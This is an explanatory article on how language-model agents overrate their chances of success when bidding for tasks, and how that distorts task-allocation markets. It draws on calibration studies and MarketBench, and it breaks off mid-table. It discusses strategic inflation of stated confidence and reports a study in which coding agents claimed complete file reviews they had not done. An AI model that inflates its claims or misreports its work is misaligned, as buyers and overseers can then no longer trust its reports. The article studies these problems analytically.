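# Overconfident bidding by language-model agents and the failure of task-allocation markets

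## How agents bid for tasks and how an inflated bid wins

In a task-allocation market, a buyer with a task invites bids from several agents, and one of them gets the job. Computer scientists have studied such markets since at least 1980 as a way to spread work across networks of machines. Today the bidders may be language-model agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can plan a job, call software tools and carry out the work over many steps. A bid may be a price, the agent's stated chance of success, or a score that the buyer computes from both.

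The buyer wants to hire the agent most likely to do the job well for the money, but often knows little beyond what each agent reports about itself. An agent that overrates itself then has an edge over an equally good or better agent that does not. The amount of harm depends on whether agents differ in their errors in rating themselves, how many agents bid, and whether anyone can check the claims.

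### From sensor networks to language models

The usual template is the Contract Net Protocol, which Smith (1980) designed for a network of computers, or nodes, that work together on one problem. A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and states the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract as soon as a satisfactory one arrives. If none has arrived by the deadline, the manager takes the most acceptable bid or announces the task again. The winner, now the contractor, carries out the task and sends back a report. It may also split the task into parts and act as their manager, putting them out for bids in the same way.

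Smith's example is a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic. One manager, node 25, needs nodes with sensors in a certain area, and requests each bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. Node 42 replies with its latitude, its longitude and a list of three sensors. The award specifies which two to use. The bid contains only facts about the node's position and equipment, with no estimates.

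Smith had little cause to worry about bidders that misdescribe themselves. Others could check the facts in a bid, and a false bid would not benefit any node, since they all served the same goal. The protocol did restrict bidding to idle nodes, but this was to limit message traffic and to keep a node from bidding on more than it could process. The failure Smith planned for was a node breaking down. When that happens, its manager detects it and announces the task again.

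Researchers first dropped the assumption that agents share a goal. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) modelled agents with disparate goals that coordinate by making promises and deals. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the Contract Net with a penalty that a contractor pays if it cannot complete a task. This work dealt with differences in what agents want, but an agent built on a language model may also not know what it can do.

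In *COALESCE*, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the cycle for such agents. A client agent splits a large job into subtasks, looks for outside agents with the right skills, and compares the cost of doing each subtask itself with the price, delay and risk of hiring. Contractors can advertise through Agent Cards, the skill listings in the Agent2Agent protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. Bhatt and colleagues point out that proposals from language-model agents are harder to judge because the agents' skills are often qualitative and their execution probabilistic. An Agent Card may truthfully list "database migration" without showing whether the agent completes nine such migrations in ten or only five. In their trial on 240 real tasks, outsourcing cut costs by 20.3%, but the saving shrank to 1.9% when the method's random trial of alternatives failed. This suggests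 that the decision rule alone missed most of the saving. The figures measure cost and do not show whether the most capable contractor got the work.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models an agent's knowledge of its own abilities. Each agent has a type, a list of numbers that governs how productive it is. The client cannot observe the type, and the agent knows it only imperfectly. The agent can run private experiments on itself, at a cost, and use the results to update its estimate, but some aspects of its type come to light only in real jobs. These are assumptions in a position paper, not findings, but the model isolates what has changed since 1980, which is that an agent must forecast its own performance before it can bid sensibly.

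### Measuring a forecast about oneself

Suppose four agents each attempt the same ten tasks, five of a familiar kind and five of an unfamiliar kind. Each agent completes four of the familiar tasks and two of the unfamiliar ones. The agents differ only in the success probabilities they state beforehand.

| Agent | Stated, familiar tasks | Stated, unfamiliar tasks | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier skill | Discrimination |
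|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Flat, inflated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| Sorted, inflated | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.71 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. The sorted agent is calibrated because it states 0.80 on five tasks and completes four of them, then states 0.40 on five and completes two. Expected calibration error puts a number on departures from this. One groups the tasks by stated probability, takes the gap between the average statement and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of tasks. For the sorted, inflated agent the gaps are 0.15 and 0.35, and the average is 0.25. (With few tasks in a group, luck alone produces gaps, so small samples make agents look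 worse calibrated than they are.)

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The inflated agent, which states 0.90 for all ten tasks but succeeds at only six, therefore gets a poor score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

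A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were to predict. Brier skill therefore compares the agent with a forecaster that always states the overall success rate. It is one minus the ratio of the agent's score to that forecaster's score. Here the forecaster states 0.60 and scores 0.24, so the sorted agent has a skill of 1 − 0.20/0.24 = 0.17. A skill of zero means that the agent's forecasts are no more accurate than stating the average every time, and a negative skill means that the buyer would do better to use the average instead.

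Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A common measure is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher probability, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The sorted agent scores 17 out of 24, or 0.71, compared with an expected 0.50 for random guessing.

A flat agent, which states its overall success rate on every task, has a calibration error of zero, but its estimates don't show which tasks it is better at. This can lead an auction to assign tasks badly even when no agent is overconfident on average. Suppose agent X completes 90% of database tasks and 30% of interface tasks, agent Y does the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. Each agent succeeds 60% of the time overall and states 60% on every task. The buyer has to choose at random between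 tied bids, so only 60% of tasks are completed on average. Assigning database tasks to X and interface tasks to Y would raise this to 90%.

An agent that overstates its chances of success is easier to correct if it still gives higher numbers to the tasks it is more likely to complete. A buyer with a record of its results can treat a stated 0.95 as 0.80 and a stated 0.75 as 0.40. This kind of correction does not help with an agent that states the same number for every task. MarketBench, a benchmark in which six models bid for software repairs, provides direct evidence of which pattern real models follow.

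### An award to the wrong agent

Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks of some kind and states a 75% chance of success, while agent B completes 60% and states 90%. Both ask the same price. The buyer goes by the stated numbers and picks B, so the chance of success is 60% instead of 80%. This is a misaward, meaning that the task went to one agent when a better one was available.

Let an agent's true success rate be q and its error e be the stated probability minus the true one. B wins whenever q_B + e_B > q_A + e_A, which is the same as e_B − e_A > q_A − q_B. Here the errors differ by 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35 and the abilities by 0.20, so B wins. If both agents had overstated by 15 points, the difference between their errors would have been zero, and A would have won with a bid of 95% against B's 75%. When all bidders are equally overconfident, the right agent still wins, but the buyer will expect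 too much and may pay for work that was not worth commissioning. This no longer holds near the top of the scale, where the bids are all so close to 100% that the buyer cannot use them to choose between agents.

The best choice of agent also depends on price. Suppose success is worth 100 to the buyer, who pays the winner whether or not it succeeds. If A succeeds 80% of the time and asks 30, the buyer gains 80 − 30 = 50 on average from choosing A. If B succeeds 60% of the time and asks 5, the buyer gains 60 − 5 = 55 on average from choosing B. B is then the better choice, even though it overstated its chance of success.

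### The winner's curse

Winning bids tend to be too high even when no bidder has a tendency to exaggerate. Suppose five agents each complete 70% of tasks. Each bids 0.70 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the buyer picks the highest bid. The highest of five bids is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning bid is about 0.82. With ten bidders, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected winning bid is about 0.85. In both cases, the winner still succeeds 70% of the time. The buyer selects the agent with the largest upward error, and that error tends to grow with the number of bidders. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, though in their standard case the winner suffers rather than the buyer.

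Because these agents are equally able, the buyer is disappointed but has not misawarded the task, since any other choice would also have given 70%. When agents differ in ability, the weaker one can win, but the average loss can be small. If one of two agents has a true advantage of 5 points, with errors of the same size as before, the weaker agent wins about 36% of the time, which lowers the average success rate by 1.8 points. If the advantage is 20 points, the weaker agent wins about 8% of the time, which lowers the average by 1.6 points. Choosing Agent B above lowers the chance of success by the full 20 points on every task, because its error recurs. Errors that all bidders share do less damage than independent ones. If half of the error variance has a common cause, such as similar models all mistaking the same task for an easy one, the expected winning statement with five bidders falls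 from 0.82 to 0.78.

Language models suffer from the winner's curse in its standard form. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran common-value auctions, in which the prize has the same value for every bidder but no bidder knows that value. In their baseline design, the value lies between 20 and 29, and each bidder sees the value plus a private error between −20 and +20. The highest of four such signals exceeds the true value by 12 on average, and the highest of seven by 15, so a bidder has to discount its signal more when it faces more rivals. In the runs below, the bidders were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to maximize expected profit. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

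| Bidders | First-price: mean winner profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: mean winner profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

People make the same mistake. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 laboratory experiment in which human winners lost about 1.68 with four bidders and 3.68 with seven. But the winner's curse may not explain all of the model's losses. If these runs kept the baseline range of values, the prize was worth 24.5 on average, and the winner among seven bidders paid about 30, which is more than the prize could ever be worth. A bidder that failed to allow for its rivals but still used the range in its instructions would not have paid that much.

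Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a later model that reasons at length before it answers, in separate auctions with three bidders. Its bids were within 1.4% of the theoretical optimum in sealed auctions where each bidder knew its own value for the prize. In first-price auctions where the prize was worth the same to every bidder, its bids deviated from the optimum by 30%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. All five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

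The auction results apply only partly to task bidding, because valuing a prize differs from judging one's own ability. The experimenters give each bidder a signal of the prize's value and disclose how noisy it is, so the bidder can calculate the right discount. An agent bidding for a task has to produce the signal itself, by looking at the task and estimating how well it would do, and it may not know the size or even the direction of its error. A common-value prize is also worth the same whoever wins, so it can't go to the wrong bidder, and the winner bears any loss from overbidding. With tasks, success rates differ between agents, so an inflated bid can win the task for a less capable agent, and the buyer bears the loss if it pays regardless of the result. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4o neglects what winning implies about its signal, but they don't show how well any model knows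 what it can do.

### Honest overconfidence and strategic inflation

An agent is overconfident when its stated success probability is higher, on average, than its realized success rate. The agent may be sincere, or it may state more than it believes in order to get the job, which is strategic inflation. If q is the true rate, b the agent's own estimate and r the number it reports, then

r − q = (b − q) + (r − b).

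The first term on the right is honest error and the second is strategic inflation. A record of Agent B's bids and results reveals its total excess of 30 points, but not how much of it, if any, comes from each term. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between metacognition, an agent's reasoning about itself and its tasks, and strategic reasoning about competitors. Better self-assessment lets an honest agent bid more accurately, but it doesn't stop a strategic agent from exaggerating.

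An experimenter can try to distinguish overconfidence from strategic inflation by asking an agent for its confidence estimate twice, once with nothing at stake and once when the award of the task depends on the answer. A higher estimate the second time suggests strategic inflation. This inference is weaker than it seems for a language model, because the model's "belief" is only an answer to a prompt, and a change of wording can shift that answer for other reasons.

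Deliberate exaggeration and sincere overconfidence need different remedies. Suppose agents face a penalty equal to the Brier score. An agent that believes its probability of success is b and reports r expects a penalty of b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², which equals (r − b)² + b(1 − b) and is smallest when r = b. If the report affects the agent in no other way, it does best by reporting what it believes. But an overconfident agent that sincerely believes 90% will keep reporting 90%, at least until it learns from its losses that this is too high.

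### Three grades of failure

Writers on agent markets have used "collapse" for outcomes of very different severity. A misaward affects a single task, while market underperformance means that the auction does worse over a whole run of tasks than a simple alternative, such as always using one model or having a central router assign tasks without collecting bids.

An auction can award some tasks to the wrong agent and still do better than using one agent for everything. Take X and Y again, the database and interface specialists, and suppose their bids improve enough to send three tasks in four to the right agent. The market then completes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of tasks. That beats the 60% from always using X or always using Y, but falls short of the 90% from a router that can tell a database task from an interface task. With A and B, where A is better at everything and charges the same,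 always using A gives 80%. No auction between those two can beat that, and every misaward lowers its result further. An auction can improve on always using the best single agent only where the agents have different strengths or prices, and whether its results look good depends on the alternative it is compared with.

Unravelling is the most serious of the three and develops over time as buyers and agents react. Buyers who cannot tell reliable agents from unreliable ones will pay only for average quality, so reliable agents leave or stop investing and the average falls further, as in George Akerlof's "lemons" argument about used cars. Zhang and colleagues expect hidden quality to matter most when an AI agent is new and the public has little experience of it. They expect people to adopt such an agent more slowly and pay less for it, and the agent to have fewer chances to learn on real jobs.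 A market can keep awarding tasks to the wrong agents without unravelling if reliable agents still win enough work to make staying worthwhile. Verified capability signals counteract unravelling. These are test results, attestations or records of outcomes that someone other than the agent can check, though Zhang and colleagues warn that benchmark scores are often only weakly linked to real-world performance.

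## Three tests of whether agents know which tasks they can do

A buyer that chooses agents by their stated success probabilities relies on them to forecast their own work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such forecasts in three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. None of the experiments was an auction. The models had no rivals and nothing to gain from stating a higher probability, so the results mostly reflect honest overconfidence and provide little evidence about strategic inflation.

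### Forecasts before a single attempt

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues showed a model one task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the task correctly in a single attempt. They also warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake, but they did not tell the model to avoid overconfidence. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before answering, so that a model could not solve the task before estimating its chance of success.

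Every model's average forecast of success was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most models were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the tasks they would fail. This ability improved with general capability only in the Claude family, and most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. A buyer choosing among these models could not have assumed that a more capable model would forecast better.

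### Accepting or declining paid work

The second experiment added hypothetical payments. The prompt cast the model as a software contractor and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks in a row. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each offer, the model estimated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. It received no such feedback on tasks it declined. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the prompt, along with an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

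The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the pools had been fixed, so they received a slightly altered set.) There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, and each model went through all of them, with tasks drawn at random to fill each pattern. Half the tasks were therefore solvable. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

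Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell much further, to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The later Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, did worse than all the Sonnet models. Discrimination improved only slightly in most models and got worse in several of the smaller ones.

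Forecasts may have moved so little partly because eight results are little evidence. If an agent starts at 90% and gives that estimate the weight of 20 past results, four successes and four failures should lower it only to (18 + 4)/(20 + 8) = 79%. The experiment can't show whether the models reasoned like this.

A small drop in the forecasts can still have a large effect on profit. If an agent accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share c of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (a − c)/2, because the two kinds are equally common. Suppose the agent accepts only tasks that it rates at 80% or more. At first it gives a forecast of 95% for four-fifths of the solvable tasks and two-fifths of the unsolvable ones, and 85% for all the others, so it accepts everything and breaks even. After some failures it lowers every forecast by 10 points. It now accepts only the tasks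 it first rated at 95%, and its average profit rises to (0.80 − 0.40)/2 = 0.20 per contract. Its average forecast has fallen from 91% to 81%, which is still 31 points too high, and its discrimination is still 0.70.

This is roughly the explanation that Barkan and colleagues give. With a dollar to win and a dollar to lose, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept any task it rates above 50%. The models' decisions followed a cutoff quite consistently, but the cutoff was higher than that, which suggests risk aversion. If p is the cutoff when the agent has w dollars, and u(w) is the value it places on having them, then at the cutoff it is indifferent between accepting and declining:

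p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a cutoff of 80% gives u(−1) = −4, so the agent acts as if losing its first dollar were four times as bad as winning one is good. Barkan and colleagues applied the equation at each level of wealth and found that every model was risk-averse throughout. They conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts, and that results were poor because the forecasts were too high. The format may have helped keep decisions consistent with forecasts, since the model wrote its percentage immediately before its yes or no, and a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written.

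The choice of tasks limits what the second experiment implies for auctions. The two pools hold 464 of the 1,140 tasks. The 676 left out are tasks that some models solved and others failed, and it matters which agent gets the work only on tasks like these. The experiment shows that caution can keep an agent away from work that no model in the study could do, but it doesn't test whether an agent knows when to leave a task to a better agent.

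### Forecasts during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent fixes by reading and editing a code repository. One task had a technical fault, so they ran 499. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call it had to estimate its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told each agent in the prompt that they were testing its estimates, not its success at the task.

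All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the experimenters had expected forecasts to improve as an agent got to know a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call in only four of the ten cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. In the Sonnet models, discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which opened a gap between these and the tasks they would fail, but forecasts on the latter kept rising slowly until much of the gap had closed. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

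The versions that reason at length before acting, including GPT-5.1 at medium effort and Sonnet 4.5, forecast no better than the others and sometimes worse. The first two experiments had excluded such reasoning, so one might have blamed the poor forecasts on its absence.

### Newer models

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three models from around the end of 2025. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a fix typically spans several files. A separate agent built on the same model made each forecast. For forecasts made before the attempt, this agent could read the repository but not edit it or run code. Other forecasts came a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and once the fix was complete.

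| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Forecast after | Discrimination before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 |

Every model's advance forecasts were at least 35 points too high. All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had forecast their overall success rate on every task (0.23 against 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex). The evidence on discrimination is weaker because there were so few successes. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Opus 4.5, so either model might be doing little better than chance.

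Confidence fell during the attempts, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different models and tasks of different difficulty, and they differed in whether the working agent or a separate one made the forecast. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. The fall in confidence was no more informative than the rise. Kaddour and colleagues found that average confidence never differed by more than 5 points between successful and failed attempts, so a buyer could not have used it to decide which attempts to stop.

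Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models over a longer span, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times, and rated its confidence after each run. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents gave these ratings after doing the work, so the improvement may not carry over to bids. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also suggests that calibration has improved in ratings made with the agent's run in view. Across three sets of results, expected calibration error fell from 0.11, 0.40 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.09, 0.08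 and 0.18 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Many agents were markedly better calibrated on the cleaned set, because an agent that solves a task looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Some coding tasks may also be faulty, but only a great many faulty tasks could explain a 35-point gap.

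However, MarketBench, which does collect bids, found that some models are underconfident. An auction that mixes them with overconfident models can award tasks to the wrong agent, as in the example of agents A and B. Agents can also underestimate their own speed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their time, tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and found that their forecasts of how long a task would take them were mostly too long. Because those forecasts were only about speed, they don't show whether these newer models still overrate their chances of success.

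### How the question changes the bid

Opus 4.5 rated its chances on the same 100 tasks at 64% before starting, 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% at the end. If a buyer collects one agent's estimate from the task description and another's after a trial run, the difference could easily reflect the timing more than the agents. Asking later doesn't reliably fix this. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which stated their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Discrimination averaged 0.85 at the last step but no more than 0.60 at the halfway point. The paper attributes this partly to agents changing course. On BrowseComp, one of its three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and an agent's confidence in a line it later drops is a poor guide to the final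 answer. The estimate becomes useful only after the agent has done most of the work, which is too late for a bid.

Some agents' initial confidence does not help predict which tasks they will complete. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports an extreme case from Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, working on simulated household tasks. With random sampling turned off, the model stated exactly 50% confidence at the start of all 64 tasks in a trial. A buyer collecting bids at that point could not have used them to tell the tasks apart, although the model's confidence across all the steps of a run did help to separate successes from failures.

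The figures from Kaddour and colleagues also show how badly an auction could go if it took such forecasts at face value. At equal prices, Gemini 3 Pro would have won nearly every task because its forecasts averaged 99%, and about 22% of the tasks would have succeeded. Assigning every task to GPT-5.2-Codex would have raised the success rate to 35%. These estimates are calculated from averages, not from an actual auction, but a gap like this would be market underperformance rather than just a few misawards.

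A buyer with an agent's past results could correct most of its overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction curve to GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings of finished work, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Discrimination stayed at 0.58, so the buyer would still learn little about which tasks suit the agent. The results also have to come from someone other than the agent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked coding agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs their final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

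Letting agents decline work gives the buyer a signal besides their forecasts. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5's decisions to accept or decline were more realistic than its forecasts, because it accepted about half the work while still forecasting success on well over half. An auction that requires a number from every agent on every task loses this signal. However, the signal depends on the agent bearing some of the cost of failure. If success earned $1 and failure cost nothing, a profit-seeking agent would accept every task it had any chance of completing.

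Declining can also make a misaward more likely. Agents A and B from the earlier example state 75% and 90%, although A is better. If both face the one-dollar penalty and accept only tasks they rate at 80% or more, A declines and B takes the job.

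## MarketBench: six models bid for software repairs

Rohit Krishnan, who writes about technology, and the economist Andrey Fradkin released MarketBench in April 2026 to test whether language models can assess themselves well enough to take part in a market. MarketBench had six models forecast their success on 93 software repairs, then converted the forecasts into bids in simulated auctions. In a smaller live experiment, the same models bid against each other for 50 repairs, and the winners did the work.

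### Why a market might beat a fixed choice

Most people who write software with AI use whichever model their tool selects by default. Krishnan and Fradkin, in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, compare this to central planning. Their case for a market comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. With AI agents, that knowledge is about which agent suits which task. Even two agents running on the same model can suit different tasks, because an agent also includes its tools, its environment and the context its operator supplies.

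The paper's formal argument has a strong, expensive agent H and a weaker, cheaper agent L. An attempt costs c_H for H and c_L for L, and a completed task is worth v, which is more than either cost. Let h be the share of tasks that only H can complete, l the share that only L can complete, b the share that both can, and n the share that neither can. Without the market, the buyer can always use H, always use L, or run both and keep whatever works. In the market, each agent knows beforehand whether it can complete the task and bids only if it can. The buyer takes the cheaper bid, and hires nobody if there are no bids.

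The last column below shows the average combined gain per task for the buyer and agents when v = 100, c_H = 30, c_L = 10, h = 0.3, l = 0.1, b = 0.4 and n = 0.2.

| Rule | Average gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always use H | (h + b)v − c_H | 40 |
| Always use L | (l + b)v − c_L | 40 |
| Run both | (h + l + b)v − c_H − c_L | 40 |
| Market | h(v − c_H) + (l + b)(v − c_L) | 66 |

According to Krishnan and Fradkin's Proposition 1, the market never does worse than the other three rules, and it does strictly better than any rule that sometimes makes a mistake. The proof subtracts one line from another. The market's lead over always using H, for instance, is

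l(v + c_H − c_L) + b(c_H − c_L) + n c_H.

The three terms cover tasks that H fails but L would have completed, tasks that H completes but L would have completed for less, and tasks on which H spends money for nothing. In the example, they add up to 12 + 8 + 6 = 26.

All of this gain depends on the agents knowing how likely they are to complete each task. Suppose H knows only that it completes 70% of tasks and L only that it completes 50%. H then offers an expected 70 − 30 = 40 on every task and L offers 50 − 10 = 40. The market yields 40 whichever agent it picks, so the gain disappears even though both agents are perfectly calibrated. The proposition shows how much a market would gain from agents' knowledge of individual tasks, but not whether language models have that knowledge.

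The proposition also doesn't compare the market with a central router that has its own information. A router that could sort the tasks correctly would gain 66 too. Krishnan and Fradkin doubt that routers can do this outside simple queries. Their example is a research question in a chat that began three weeks earlier, has split into several branches and has gone through dozens of rounds of compression. To choose a model for the next step, the router would have to understand all of that context.

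The same choice came up in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, the podcast Fradkin co-hosts with Seth Benzell. Benzell contrasted a platform on which companies bid for each job with asking the most capable model which model to use. Seb Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind who was giving his personal views, leaned towards the platform because buyers with limited money would want cheaper sellers to compete. Fradkin pointed out that no such market exists yet.

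### Forecasts on 93 repairs

The 93 tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a repair works. Before attempting a task, each model estimated its probability of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.) The model then attempted the task with a full set of coding tools. Three of the models are from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and one from Google (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). All six date from 2025.

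The six models' pass rates were close together, from 75.3% to 80.6%, but their average stated probabilities of success ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Gemini gave the highest forecasts and overestimated its pass rate by between 12 and 18 percentage points. The GPT models underestimated theirs, and the two Claude models came closest to their true rates. Across all six models, the average forecast was 72.7% and the average pass rate was 79.0%; without Gemini, the average forecast was about 69%. Most bidders therefore underestimated their pass rates, unlike the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments.

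The underconfidence on MarketBench probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. Opus 4.5 forecast a success rate of about 77% and solved about 81% of the tasks. On the harder tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, its success rate was 54 points lower but its forecast was only 13 points lower, which made it heavily overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.2, was also overconfident on those tasks. The two studies used different methods to obtain forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but the forecasts seem to respond too little to difficulty, which would make a model look underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

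GPT-5.2 is overconfident outside software. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 65.3% correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.395, the worst of the five. A buyer that raised GPT-5.2's bids because of its MarketBench record would increase this error.

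The forecasts of token use were further off. The median forecast was about a fifth of the tokens the model used, and Gemini's median forecast was about a fiftieth.

### From a forecast to a bid

The simulated auctions set each bid by formula. Suppose an agent receives b if its repair passes the tests and nothing if it fails. It spends c on tokens either way and pays a penalty F for failing. If it believes its chance of success is p, it expects to gain pb − c − (1 − p)F. The bid at which it breaks even is therefore

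b = (c + F(1 − p)) / p.

The penalty was $2. The buyer drew a reserve price, the most it would pay, at random between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was below the reserve. The published profits imply that the winner received the reserve price instead of its own bid. An "oracle" that knew which tasks GPT-5.2 could solve, and skipped the rest, would have earned $0.385 per task, which is about GPT-5.2's pass rate multiplied by the average reserve of $0.50. Under this payment rule, an agent does best to bid its break-even price, because a higher bid risks losing profitable work and a lower one risks winning work at a loss.

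Because the penalty is large, small differences in stated confidence produce large differences in the bid. Ignoring token costs, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% gives a bid of 2 × 0.071 / 0.929 = $0.15, which is below the reserve about 85% of the time. A forecast of 80.6%, equal to the highest pass rate among the six models, gives a bid of $0.48 and wins about 52% of the time. A forecast of two-thirds gives a bid of $1, which never wins.

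These figures explain the two most striking results. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, almost exactly the share its average forecast implies. GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, the share an agent would win if it forecast 68% on every task. A lower average with a few much higher forecasts would produce the same result.

Each simulated auction had one bidder, which only had to beat the reserve price. Gemini's wins therefore didn't stop GPT-5.2 from winning, and if all six models had stated 93%, each would have won about 85% of the time. The results show how confidence affects the chance of beating the reserve price, but not whether an overconfident agent would crowd out a better one. If the six had bid against each other using their average forecasts, Gemini would have won nearly every auction, but the average success rate could have fallen by at most 5.3 points, the gap between the best and worst pass rates.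 Fradkin and Krishnan later ran auctions with competing bidders, in which rewording the prompt had a larger effect on the bids than changing the payment rule had on the accuracy of the awards.

A simple case shows how much each kind of error costs the bidder under these rules. If an agent completes 80% of tasks, pays the full $2 for each failure, spends nothing on tokens and bids b on every task, its average profit per task offered is 0.8(1 − b²)/2 − 0.4(1 − b).

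| What the agent states | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% on every task | $0.15 | 85% | $0.05 |
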